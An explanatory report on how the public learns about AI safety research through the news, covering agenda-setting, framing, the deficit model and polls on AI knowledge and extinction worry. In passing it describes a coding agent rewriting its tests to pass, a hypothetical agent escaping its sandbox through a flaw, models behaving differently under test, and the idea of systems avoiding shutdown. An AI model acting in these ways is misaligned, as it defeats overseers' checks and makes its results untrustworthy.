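# Public understanding of AI safety research and the role of the news media

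## What is AI safety research, and how does a finding reach a newspaper reader?

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm, through misuse, accidents or a loss of human control, and how to prevent it. Researchers work at companies that build AI models, universities, government institutes and nonprofits. They publish their results mostly in long technical documents that few people outside the field read, so the public learns about the subject mostly through the news.

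*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sorts AI safety research into four areas. Risk assessment means estimating how likely and how severe a harm would be, for example by measuring how much a model adds to what an attacker could do alone. Development covers ways of building safer systems, such as filtering weapons-related text out of the data a model learns from. Control means watching a system once it is running and stepping in when something goes wrong. Societal resilience means preparing for failures that happen despite these efforts, for example by screening commercial orders for DNA. The 2026 edition was the first to give resilience a separate heading, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

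*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, biological weapons), malfunctions (unreliable output and, at the extreme, systems that operate outside anyone's control) and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact, all of which the 2025 edition covered. Many newspaper readers would count those as AI safety too, so a story about "AI risk" in the everyday sense may have nothing to do with the research the report covers.

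### The basic terms

A *developer* is a company that trains and releases AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Casper and Mindermann describe one in which researchers give a model software tasks that take a human professional seconds, minutes or hours, and record how reliably it completes them. What a system can do may differ from what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to write malicious code but almost never do so unasked.

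An *outside evaluator* is an organization that tests AI models developed by others. Examples include the British government's AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units of text those companies normally charge for. Its independence is also limited because outsiders can't test an unreleased model until the developer grants access. METR is concerned partly with *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

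A *system card*, which some developers and researchers call a "model card", is the document in which a developer reports a model's test results and safeguards, usually on release day. It might record that testers could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon, and that the developer added safeguards for that reason. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in these circumstances in 2025. "Could not rule out" is a much weaker claim than "showed", and the difference matters whenever the finding is repeated.

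An *agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions with little human direction. An agent asked to repair a website may open files, edit code, run the result and hand part of the job to a second agent, without a person approving each step. *Misalignment* means that a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended, as when a coding agent asked to make a program pass its tests rewrites the tests instead. The word describes behaviour, so researchers can use it without settling whether a machine wants anything.

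An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did so, or acted outside what it was authorised to do. Casper and Mindermann cite Anthropic's disclosure that attackers had misused its model for a largely automated set of cyberattacks in 2025. A test can also become an incident if an agent leaves its test environment and reaches somebody else's computers.

### From the test to the reader

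In a hypothetical test, an outside evaluator gives an AI agent the same software task 100 times inside a sandbox, a closed computer environment, and tells it to stay off the internet. In 8 of the runs, the agent uses a flaw in the sandbox to get online. The evaluator had switched off the developer's safeguards beforehand to see what the model would do without them.

Selection starts with the test. The evaluators choose the task, the number of runs and the safeguards, and the developer decides how much access they get. Casper and Mindermann warn that outcomes may depend substantially on how evaluators set the system up, and that laboratory results translate poorly to real-world use. Bengio and colleagues add that models now distinguish tests from ordinary use more often, so a reassuring result may mean less than it seems to.

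Researchers decide what to include in the technical report, which is usually the fullest account of a finding that the public will ever get. It includes the 8 in 100 figure, the disabled safeguards and the sandbox. When a developer writes a system card about its own model, it also decides which tests to mention at all.

Then somebody shortens it, which may be the communications staff at a company or the scientists themselves at an institute. Bengio and colleagues wrote nearly 150 pages before their glossary, and they also summarized the year's changes in seven bullet points on a single page. At this stage the invented finding might become "in some tests the model left its test environment", which is true but omits the number and the fact that safeguards were disabled.

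A reporter decides whether there is a story and whom to call about it. McCombs and Shaw wrote in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972) that a newspaper used about 15 percent of the material available on a given day. Much of the AI material that gets used comes from industry. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen cites a 2018 study of the British press, led by J. Scott Brennen, which found that nearly 60 percent of articles on AI were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry also supplied 33 percent of the sources, almost twice the share from universities. Those figures predate the boom in chatbots. Still, a system card usually comes out on the same day as the product, and a reporter with room for only one story has an obvious reason to write about the product.

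The editor decides a story's length, position and, in many newsrooms, headline. Readers take these as signals of how much a subject matters. In *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, McCombs lists the lead story on page one, the size of a headline and the opening item of a newscast among such cues.

Coverage of Bengio and colleagues' report shows how much such choices can differ. Its press release, which the Australian news agency AAP ran as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, stated that many safeguards are improving but current techniques for managing risk remain fallible. The headline of *AI Safety Report 2026*, on the German technology site heise online, continues with the words "Existing AI safety practices are insufficient", which covers only the second point and puts it more strongly. *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging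 Risks*, in Security Management, a trade magazine for security professionals, opened with deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks. Both are defensible ways to summarise a long document, but a person who saw only that headline or that opening would not guess that safeguards had improved.

After publication, other outlets rewrite the story, producers cut it to a script and social media users share the headline, all working mostly from the story itself. In coding television news, McCombs and Shaw counted any item of 45 seconds or more, or roughly 110 spoken words, as major. After this retelling, the invented finding may have become "AI breaks out of lab". Few people go back to the technical report, which they would need to find the 8 in 100 figure.

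The reader makes the last decision and may stop at the headline or skip the story. McCombs and Shaw quote the sociologist Bernard Berelson's remark that on any single subject many "hear" but few "listen".

News coverage also feeds into research. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) point out that many entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms from AI, are based on newspaper articles. Researchers who count incidents may therefore miss events that no newspaper covered. Some findings also begin with journalists. Allaham and colleagues credit investigative reporters with helping to expose the Dutch child benefit scandal and the failings of COMPAS, an American algorithm for predicting reoffending.

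### Agenda-setting, framing and the deficit model

*Agenda-setting* is the influence of news coverage on which subjects people think are important. McCombs and Shaw tested the idea during the 1968 American presidential campaign. They asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote, what they saw as the key issues. They also ran a *content analysis* of nine newspapers, magazines and broadcasters that served the town, coding a sample of news items by fixed rules and counting what the items contained. The voters' emphasis on the issues matched that of the major news items almost perfectly, with a correlation of .967 out of a possible 1.

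McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that the correlation did not prove an effect. They had compared voters as a group with the media as a group, so they could not show that any one person's priorities followed those of any one newspaper. They answered the suspicion that editors were simply following local opinion by pointing out that five of the nine outlets were national and none of the other four came from Chapel Hill.

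Allaham and colleagues apply the idea to AI, arguing that coverage influences opinion most where people have little direct experience. That premise now holds less well for everyday use of AI, since Bengio and colleagues put the number of people who use leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more. But asking a chatbot for a recipe does not show people how a model performs in a biological weapons evaluation, so they still depend on someone else's account of that.

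*Framing* is the choice of which aspects of a subject to stress. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that a frame promotes a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy, and that what it omits can matter as much as what it includes. His best-known example is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the safe option was worded as "200 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it, compared with 22 percent when it was worded as "400 people will die".

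A news story could likewise present the 8 runs in 100 as a laboratory's carelessness, which calls for stricter rules, or as a test that worked, which calls for little action. The *tool framing*, which describes AI as an instrument that does only what its users make it do, is also a frame in Entman's sense because it places the cause with the user and leaves little room for a malfunction that nobody asked for. Entman thought that reporters could follow every rule of objectivity and still convey one dominant frame, because a few opposing facts scattered through a story do not give readers a second way to understand it. He also cautioned that readers may not adopt a story's frame, since they bring their own ideas. Agenda-setting research later moved closer to the study of framing. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe how it expanded from studying the prominence of issues to also studying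 the prominence of particular attributes of those issues.

The *deficit model* is the assumption that public attitudes to science differ from scientists' because the public lacks facts. If it holds, more information should close the gap. The sociologist Brian Wynne made the classic case against it, and later experiments have added to the evidence. His *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) draws on interviews with sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, where rain had deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Government scientists first said there would be no effect. Six weeks later the government banned the sale of sheep from the area, supposedly for three weeks, and then extended the ban indefinitely. The scientists had relied on a model of how caesium behaves in clay soils, but the Cumbrian fells are acid peat.

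Many farmers also refused to believe that the caesium came from Chernobyl. They suspected the nearby nuclear plant at Sellafield, where the authorities had covered up the extent of a reactor fire in 1957. Officials later conceded that only about half of the caesium was from Chernobyl and that the rest came from other sources, including the 1957 fire. The farmers were judging the people who brought them the facts by their long record, which explains their scepticism better than a shortage of facts does. Wynne's evidence comes from interviews in one unusual community, close to a nuclear site with a history of secrecy, so people may not weigh a statement from an AI company in the same way.

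Wynne's conclusions annoyed some scientists. In *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review of a book Wynne co-edited, the biologist Wolpert complained that the contributors were uniformly hostile to the deficit model and showed little sign of understanding science themselves. The editors replied in *Lessons at the sharp end* (Times Higher Education, 1996) that scientists' understanding of the public matters at least as much as the public's understanding of science.

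### Knowledge, worry and knowledge of the findings

People often confuse three things that need to be measured separately: knowledge of AI, worry about it, and knowledge of what researchers have found. Knowledge of AI includes what a model is, how it learns from data, and what an agent can do. Knowing what researchers have found means being able to say, even roughly, that somebody tested a certain kind of system under certain conditions and saw a certain result.

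People's experience with AI, their knowledge of safety research and their level of worry can be out of step. A programmer who works with agents all day may never have opened a system card. Someone whose picture of AI comes from films may be very worried, and may even be right about the direction of the evidence, without having seen any of it. A close reader of METR's publications may be fairly calm. American surveys from 2026 find a similar mismatch in the general population, with widespread worry but little knowledge of how AI works.

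The remedies therefore differ. A school course on how models work would improve general knowledge but might not cover the latest evaluations. Weeks of front-page stories could make people more worried without much changing either kind of knowledge. Even a finding reported with its numbers and conditions intact can fail to persuade people who have learned to distrust whoever is reporting it.

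## What do people know about AI and its risks, and how worried are they?

At least half of Americans are worried about AI, and they do poorly on tests of how well they understand it. Surveys cover both worry and understanding fairly well, but they provide much less evidence on whether people know what safety researchers have found.

Most of the detailed surveys are American, so they are a poor guide to opinion in regions where attitudes differ. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, describes Southeast Asian countries as consistently the most optimistic about AI, while North Americans and Europeans expect less of it.

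### How well do people understand AI?

The largest recent test comes from the National AI Opinion Monitor, a project led by researchers at Rutgers University, which surveyed 5,154 American adults in July 2026. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the university's announcement of the results, reports that 59 percent of respondents claimed to understand the basics of how AI works. When asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, respondents scored 48 percent on average. Among people who use AI every day, 82 percent claimed to understand the basics, but their average score was only 49 percent.

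The average of 48 percent is slightly below the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin for each statement. How poor a result this is depends on whether people could answer "not sure", which the announcement doesn't specify. They could in the project's 2024 survey. According to Schumann, of the university's communications office, respondents to that survey classified eight statements, three of them true, as accurate, inaccurate or "not sure". They scored only for correct classifications, and 23 percent got five or more right, compared with about 36 percent expected from coin tosses. One likely reason is that many people answered "not sure", though widespread misconceptions would also lower scores.

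If the 2026 test kept the "don't know" option, its 48 percent score also counts those answers as if they were wrong, and people were right more than 48 percent of the time when they gave an answer. If it didn't, the average respondent did no better than chance. The announcement also doesn't list the 12 statements, so it's hard to judge how difficult they were. The result for daily users is more reliable because everyone took the same test.

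Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor of the Rutgers report, concludes that using AI seems to raise confidence much faster than knowledge. That's plausible, but a single survey compares different people, and confident people may be quicker to take up AI. A market research company also found the respondents online, filling quotas for age, race, region and other traits, and people who answer surveys that way may be more at ease with technology than those who don't.

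The Searchlight Institute, a Democratic-leaning think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 adults in August 2025 and published the data. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) reanalysed it. Eighty-six percent of respondents knew that chatbots write text and answer questions, but only 39 percent knew that AI systems learn to write from huge amounts of existing text. A third wrongly thought that programmers had written down rules for how to write, and 23 percent that people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

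The results were worse when the pollsters asked what a chatbot does with a question. The answer that Mishra counts as correct, that it uses patterns it has learned to guess which words should come next, was chosen by 28 percent. Another 45 percent thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21 percent thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 percent thought a human writes each reply. Regular users did no better, with 27 percent choosing the correct answer and 44 percent the database.

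Some of the people who chose the database had a reasonable excuse, because many chatbots now search the web before they answer, though they still generate the text of the reply. "Guessing the next word" is also a rather incomplete description of what a modern system does. But neither point justifies the answer of the third of respondents who thought that programmers write the rules.

That mistake makes safety research especially hard to understand. If people think programmers write an agent's rules, and they read that a coding agent rewrote the tests it had to pass, they will conclude that a programmer told it to cheat or that the story is nonsense. To make sense of the finding, they need to know that developers train these systems on examples and feedback and can't fully predict what the systems will do. A news story rarely has room to explain this.

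People know more about the practical limits of AI than about how it works. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, 74 percent agreed that AI might be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer, and two thirds agreed that it may get a fact wrong (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*). People tend to agree with statements in polls, which could inflate these figures, but 68 percent also correctly rejected the claim that AI never makes things up if it is connected to the internet.

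Far fewer people knew the term "hallucinate", which specialists use when a model makes something up. Only 47 percent of the respondents had heard the word used this way, and 40 percent said they knew what it meant. In the Searchlight data, 51 percent picked the right meaning, while 21 percent took the word literally and thought that the AI creates images in its mind. YouGov likewise found that 34 percent of Americans could say what "LLM" stands for (large language model). Vocabulary tests will make people look less informed than they are, and if a newspaper uses "hallucinate" without explaining it, perhaps half its readers will not understand the word.

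Experience probably explains much of the difference. Eom and colleagues found that 53 percent of people had received a wrong answer from AI that sounded real. Anyone who uses a chatbot to check train times will eventually notice a mistake, but doing so won't teach them anything about evaluations.

### What have people heard about?

Most Americans have heard a fair amount about AI. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,320 adults how much they had heard, read or seen about it. Seventy-six percent answered at least "a moderate amount", compared with 78 percent in February and March (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Only 5 percent had heard nothing. Even among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 53 percent had heard at least a moderate amount.

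These answers are a rough measure of exposure. The center interviewed mostly the same people both times, and the correlation between their two answers was only .56, where 1 is a perfect match. Some people's exposure must have changed over the four months, but the average hardly moved, so a good part of the difference is probably noise in how people remember and describe what they have heard. The question also doesn't distinguish between an advertisement, a story about a share price and a report on a dangerous-capability test.

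The Annenberg questions on AI don't cover whether people have heard of any evaluation, outside evaluator or named incident. Neither do those of Eom and colleagues or those that Mishra analysed. As a result, none of them measure the part of public knowledge that depends most on the news.

Pollsters could easily measure public awareness of AI safety incidents. They could ask whether any developer has reported that one of its models left a test environment without permission, and offer "yes", "no" and "not sure" as answers. A second question could describe an invented incident. The share of people who claim to remember it would show how much of the first result is guesswork.

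Eom and colleagues came closest to a safety finding when they asked whether generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". About 42 percent agreed, 33 percent disagreed and the rest took neither side. Some who agreed may only have meant that AI has no will of its own, so the answers don't show that 42 percent of people would be surprised if an AI agent exceeded its instructions.

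### How worried are they?

In the Rutgers survey, half of Americans said they were worried about AI, and 30 percent said they were angry about it. Several pollsters have also asked about the risk of human extinction from AI, and their results seem largely inconsistent with one another.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, Public First, a research firm in London, had polled 2,064 adults for Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 percent of them thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one, so 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk.

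In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked about "high risk" and got a much lower figure, 33 percent (ABC's report, carried by The Pulse of NH as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). A poll for the magazine The Argument got a lower figure still, with 27 percent of registered voters thinking it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

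| Poll | Date and sample | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026; US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico/Public First, in The Blaze | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 adults, online | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | 9–13 October 2026; 2,545 adults, probability-based panel | High risk of human extinction | 33% |
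| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |

Most of this spread comes from the wording. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent can reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about it without calling it likely. The strongest answers from each poll are fairly close: 38 percent were very concerned, 37 percent saw a significant risk or near certainty, 33 percent saw a high risk and 27 percent thought extinction likely. About a third of Americans, then, seem to take the possibility very seriously, and roughly another third will express some concern if a pollster raises it.

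The samples differ too, though that probably matters less. The ABC poll used a probability-based panel, whose members are selected at random rather than volunteering, and some questions went to only half of the respondents. The Argument polled registered voters before the September warnings about AI, whereas Politico and Quinnipiac polled after them.

Headlines tend to use the bigger number. The 63 percent in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* includes everyone who saw at least a moderate risk. The article's first paragraph gives the range, from "certain" to "moderate". But people can see a risk without fearing it, and anyone who reads only the headline will take the figure for a measure of fear.

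Polls by campaign groups need even more care. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, commissioned the *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which polled 2,000 adults in September 2025. It found that 63 percent believed people could use AI in dangerous ways in the next few years. The question gave biological, chemical, radioactive and nuclear weapons and the blackmailing of users as examples. Safety researchers study these risks, but because the question named them, the poll can't show how many people had already heard of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), also a poll of 2,000 adults, describes public knowledge of AI as "broad, but not deep". The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, but its conclusion on this point is close to what the university researchers found.

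People worry more about other AI risks than about extinction. In the ABC poll, extinction came last of five risks, behind AI hacking into secure computer systems (73 percent saw a high risk), the loss of many jobs (65 percent), people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62 percent) and greater inequality (54 percent). The Annenberg respondents expected the most harm to privacy, children's safety online and jobs, and 57 percent expected AI to be good for medical research. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports on Chapman University's annual survey, in which AI damaging the political process ranked third among all fears and AI damaging the economy ranked seventh, while corrupt government officials ranked first, as they do every year.

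Hacking, the public's biggest worry in the ABC list, is also one of the abilities that evaluators test most directly. But someone who has never heard of a cyber evaluation can still see a high risk of AI hacking after years of stories about ordinary data breaches. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent about autonomous agents, although CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans also worry about models acting on their own.

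People also think that AI threatens society more than it threatens them. Eom and colleagues found that 49 percent saw it as very risky for society and only 24 percent as very risky for themselves. In the ABC poll, 57 percent thought AI was bad for society, while respondents were evenly split on whether it was good or bad for them personally. The news could explain this gap, since people know their own lives directly but rely on others to learn what is happening in the country. People may also assume that bad things happen to others, as psychologists find with many other risks.

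The worry is fairly shallow in that only 6 percent of the voters in The Argument's poll listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought that AI would probably end humanity but didn't put it in their top two. They may think that nobody can do anything about it or that it is a long way off, or they may have clicked "likely" without meaning much by it. Each explanation would mean something different for journalists, and the poll can't show which is true.

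### Are people worried because they don't understand AI?

Surveys give little support to the deficit model's prediction that people who know more about AI worry less about it, although the evidence is indirect.

Comparisons by education suggest that knowing more about AI does not make people less worried. In the Rutgers project's 2024 survey, 29 percent of people with graduate degrees scored high on AI knowledge, compared with 20 percent of people without a college degree. But Eom and colleagues found that worry barely differed by education. The share who saw AI as very risky for society was 48 percent among people with a high school education or less, 49 percent among those with some college and 48 percent among those with a four-year degree.

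Young adults tend to know more about AI and also worry about it more, contrary to the deficit model. Mishra found that the youngest adults were the most likely to know how AI learns to write, and in the Annenberg survey they had heard the most about AI. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 57 percent of 18- to 25-year-olds saw AI as very risky for society, compared with 44 percent of people aged 65 and over. In the ABC poll, 65 percent of adults under 30 thought that AI was bad for society. This doesn't show that knowledge makes people worry, because young people are also looking for their first jobs at a time when two thirds of the country sees a high risk that AI will eliminate many jobs.

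The evidence is mixed on whether people who use AI a lot worry less about it. Marketplace reports that they do, citing the Chapman survey. In the Annenberg survey, only 29 percent of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54 percent of people who hadn't used it in the past month. But in the Rutgers survey, 48 percent of daily users were worried, almost the same as the 50 percent of the whole population. Using AI could make people more optimistic, or people who dislike AI could avoid it. Either way, knowledge doesn't seem to explain the difference, since daily users' test scores differed little from everyone else's.

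Politics predicts some of these answers better than education does. In the ABC poll, 40 percent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24 percent of Republicans. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were concerned about it. But in the Politico poll, 17 percent of each side thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

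A better test would give people a knowledge quiz and compare how worried the high and low scorers are. The quiz would have to cover both safety findings and how AI works, because the two kinds of knowledge could have opposite effects on worry. People might find a chatbot less sinister once they learn that it predicts words, but learning what agents have done in tests might not reassure them.

### How does the public compare with researchers?

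AI experts are much more optimistic than the public about AI in general. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew Research Center put the same questions in 2024 to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts, whom it found among authors and presenters at AI conferences. Among the experts, 56 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Only 15 percent of the experts felt more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 51 percent of the public. But more than half of each group worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI.

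Many AI researchers also think AI could cause a catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) describes a survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They answered in late 2023, well before today's agents existed. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5 percent. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent of them put the chance at 10 percent or more.

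About 68 percent of the researchers thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. A risk that high is not reassuring when the possible harm is so severe, even if a good outcome is more likely.

Researchers' estimates of the risk depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts gave different wordings to different researchers, and the median estimate was 5 percent for a disaster caused by AI but 10 percent when the question specified that the disaster would come from humans' inability to control AI. These medians are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause a disaster. The difference suggests that researchers, like other people, think harder about a danger when someone describes it. The estimates are evidence that many researchers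 take the risk seriously, but they are not much use for measuring how large it is.

How much concern a survey finds can depend heavily on the question it uses. In a 2026 survey, only 3 percent of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry. This can be consistent with the AI Impacts results even if researchers haven't changed their minds. A researcher could be almost certain that AI will flood the internet with misinformation within a few years, and also put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, the median answer in the AI Impacts survey. If asked for a main worry, this researcher may well name misinformation. A question about people's main worry leaves out all their other worries, and an estimate of the chance of extinction doesn't show what else concerns them.

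Journalists can also write an alarming or a soothing story about public opinion, depending on whether they report that 27 percent of voters think extinction likely or that 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. To compare the public with researchers fairly, pollsters need to ask both the same kind of question. The polls of the public offered words such as "concerned", "moderate risk" and "likely", while AI Impacts asked researchers for percentages, so Quinnipiac's 73 percent isn't directly comparable with the researchers' 5 percent. A researcher who gives the median answer could tell Quinnipiac that he was very concerned and tell The Argument that extinction wasn't likely.

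Still, 27 percent of voters call extinction likely, which presumably means they put the chance above 50 percent. The typical AI researcher puts it far lower.

The answers also depend on which researchers are asked. Most people who publish at AI conferences work on making systems more capable, faster or cheaper, or on applying them to tasks such as analyzing medical images. Only some study how AI could cause serious harm. A specialist in compressing models knows far more than the public about how they work, but may know little about the latest evaluations.

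*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, found that 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", a basic idea in the theory of AI risk. It holds that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The experts who were least concerned were also the least familiar with such concepts.

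Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better. Knowing the arguments may make people more concerned, but people who are already concerned are also more likely to read them, and 111 experts are too few to settle the question. Many AI safety researchers also chose the field because they thought the risk was high, so a survey of them would probably find more worry than a survey of AI researchers in general, and self-selection would explain part of the difference.

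If anything, these comparisons suggest that Americans expect worse from AI than the people who build it do. But the public knows less about how AI works than researchers do, and even daily users score about 50 percent on questions about it. The public probably also knows little about what safety researchers have found, since Field's results suggest that even many AI experts are unfamiliar with the basic ideas of AI safety.

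That lag has practical consequences. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent of Americans wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slowed development, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies. But when a company announces that its new model has passed its safety tests, a person who doesn't know how such tests work has little basis for judging the claim.

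## How does calling AI "just a tool" affect attitudes to risk?

Researchers have hardly tested whether calling AI "just a tool" makes people less worried about it. A few experiments have varied how a text or video describes AI. They suggest that the description can affect how much people trust a chatbot's answers, but they provide little evidence that it changes views on risk. An AI system's behavior seems to matter much more than its description, at least when people decide whom to blame.

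### What does "just a tool" mean?

People who call AI "just a tool" may mean that it has no aims of its own, that people are responsible for what it does, or that it stays under human control. Many probably mean all three, but someone can accept one and reject another.

It's consistent to think that OpenAI should answer for everything its agents do and that those agents sometimes do things nobody at OpenAI intended. If a dog slips its lead and bites a child, the owner is responsible despite not being in control of the dog at the time, and losing control of it is a large part of what the owner did wrong. A chemical company is likewise responsible for a leak that nobody there wanted.

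A thing doesn't need aims to get out of control either, as any forest fire shows.

The claim about responsibility is also vague, because it could refer to users or developers. When someone breaks a window with a hammer, people don't blame the hammer's manufacturer, so comparing AI to a tool tends to imply that the user is responsible. That makes sense when a fraudster asks a chatbot to write scam emails, but it makes little sense when a customer asks an agent to tidy up some files and the agent deletes a database. The customer chose the task, but the developer chose how to train the agent and what safeguards to give it.

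### How do people picture AI?

Few people spontaneously describe AI as a tool. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___" and collected 11,790 usable metaphors. They sorted most of them into 20 groups, using software and their own judgement. About 10 percent of people compared AI to a tool such as a calculator, a car engine or a Swiss Army knife, 10 percent to a brain, 9 percent to a search engine, 8 percent to an assistant and 8 percent to a robot. Counting computers, search engines and libraries as tools raises the total to only about 31 percent.

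The metaphors became 34 percent more human-like over the period, on the researchers' measure. People compared AI more often to teachers, friends and assistants, and less often to computers and search engines. The share who compared it to a tool showed no statistically significant trend. The measure of human-likeness is rather rough. It uses a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it", so a person who calls AI an assistant can count as humanising it even if they are thinking of software. The data also stop in August 2024, before most people had heard much about AI agents.

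People's metaphors for AI correlated to some extent with their attitudes to it. Age, gender, race, time and AI use explained 12 percent of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and the qualities they implied raised this to 21 percent. People who compared AI to a god or a brain trusted it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less. But Cheng and colleagues point out that they can't establish causation from their data. Thinking of AI as a friend might make people trust it, or trusting it might make them more likely to call it a friend. The survey asked about trust and willingness to use AI, so we can't tell from it whether people who call AI a tool think it is less dangerous.

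Cheng and colleagues suggest that "tool" may be a more accurate picture of AI than "genie" or "god". That's hard to dispute, but "tool" could be more accurate than those two and still be misleading.

How people picture AI can affect how they use it. In *Where Information Comes From*, an interview study by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, regular chatbot users in the United States and India lacked words for how chatbots work, so they used "thinking" and "reading" instead. Some meant these words only as shorthand. Others assumed that a chatbot had read and understood the sources it listed, so they saw no need to check.

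Thinking of AI as a machine can also lead people to trust it too much. One Indian interviewee described chatbots as "nothing but a library", and many others saw them as neutral collectors of information. Unlike a library, a chatbot composes new text that may not match its sources. The interviews can't show how common such misplaced trust is, but they do suggest that thinking of AI as equipment doesn't prevent it.

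Few people seem to think that today's AI has feelings. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 how likely it was that some AI system could already perceive and feel from a point of view of its own. The median answer was 5 percent among the public and 1 percent among the researchers. Both groups thought it more likely than not by 2100.

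The same survey suggests one way the tool framing could mislead. Fifty-nine percent of the public agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and only 14 percent disagreed. Most of the public also thought an AI system would need such experience to work as a therapist or a judge, but there was no task on the list that most of the researchers thought required it. A system can break into a computer without feeling anything, but if people associate danger and ability with feelings, "it's just a tool, it doesn't feel anything" may sound like evidence that AI is safe. Dreksler and colleagues didn't test whether people reason this way.

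### Do people change their minds when the description changes?

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiment on the word "tool", reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. The videos drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of explaining a complex system. One described how language models work (machines), one described what they are good for (tools), and one presented them as social partners with intentions (companions).

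Viewers of the tool video trusted the models' output more than viewers of the companion video did, by 4.77 to 4.31 on a seven-point scale. People who saw the machine video or no video fell in between, so the experiment doesn't show that the tool video raised trust above what it would have been without a video. The tool video did make people more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted, with an average of 5.39 compared with 4.70 among those who saw no video.

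The tool video didn't change what people believed about the models' minds. One likely reason is that their ratings were already low. Across all the groups, people gave the models an average of only 1.75 out of 7 on the set of capacities that included emotions, intentions and free will. The companion video raised these ratings somewhat, and Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with 604 people in August 2025. In their first experiment, they didn't ask about risk, blame or regulation. In the second, they tested whether people accepted a model's answers to factual questions, and found that the machine video made people less likely to accept self-contradictory answers.

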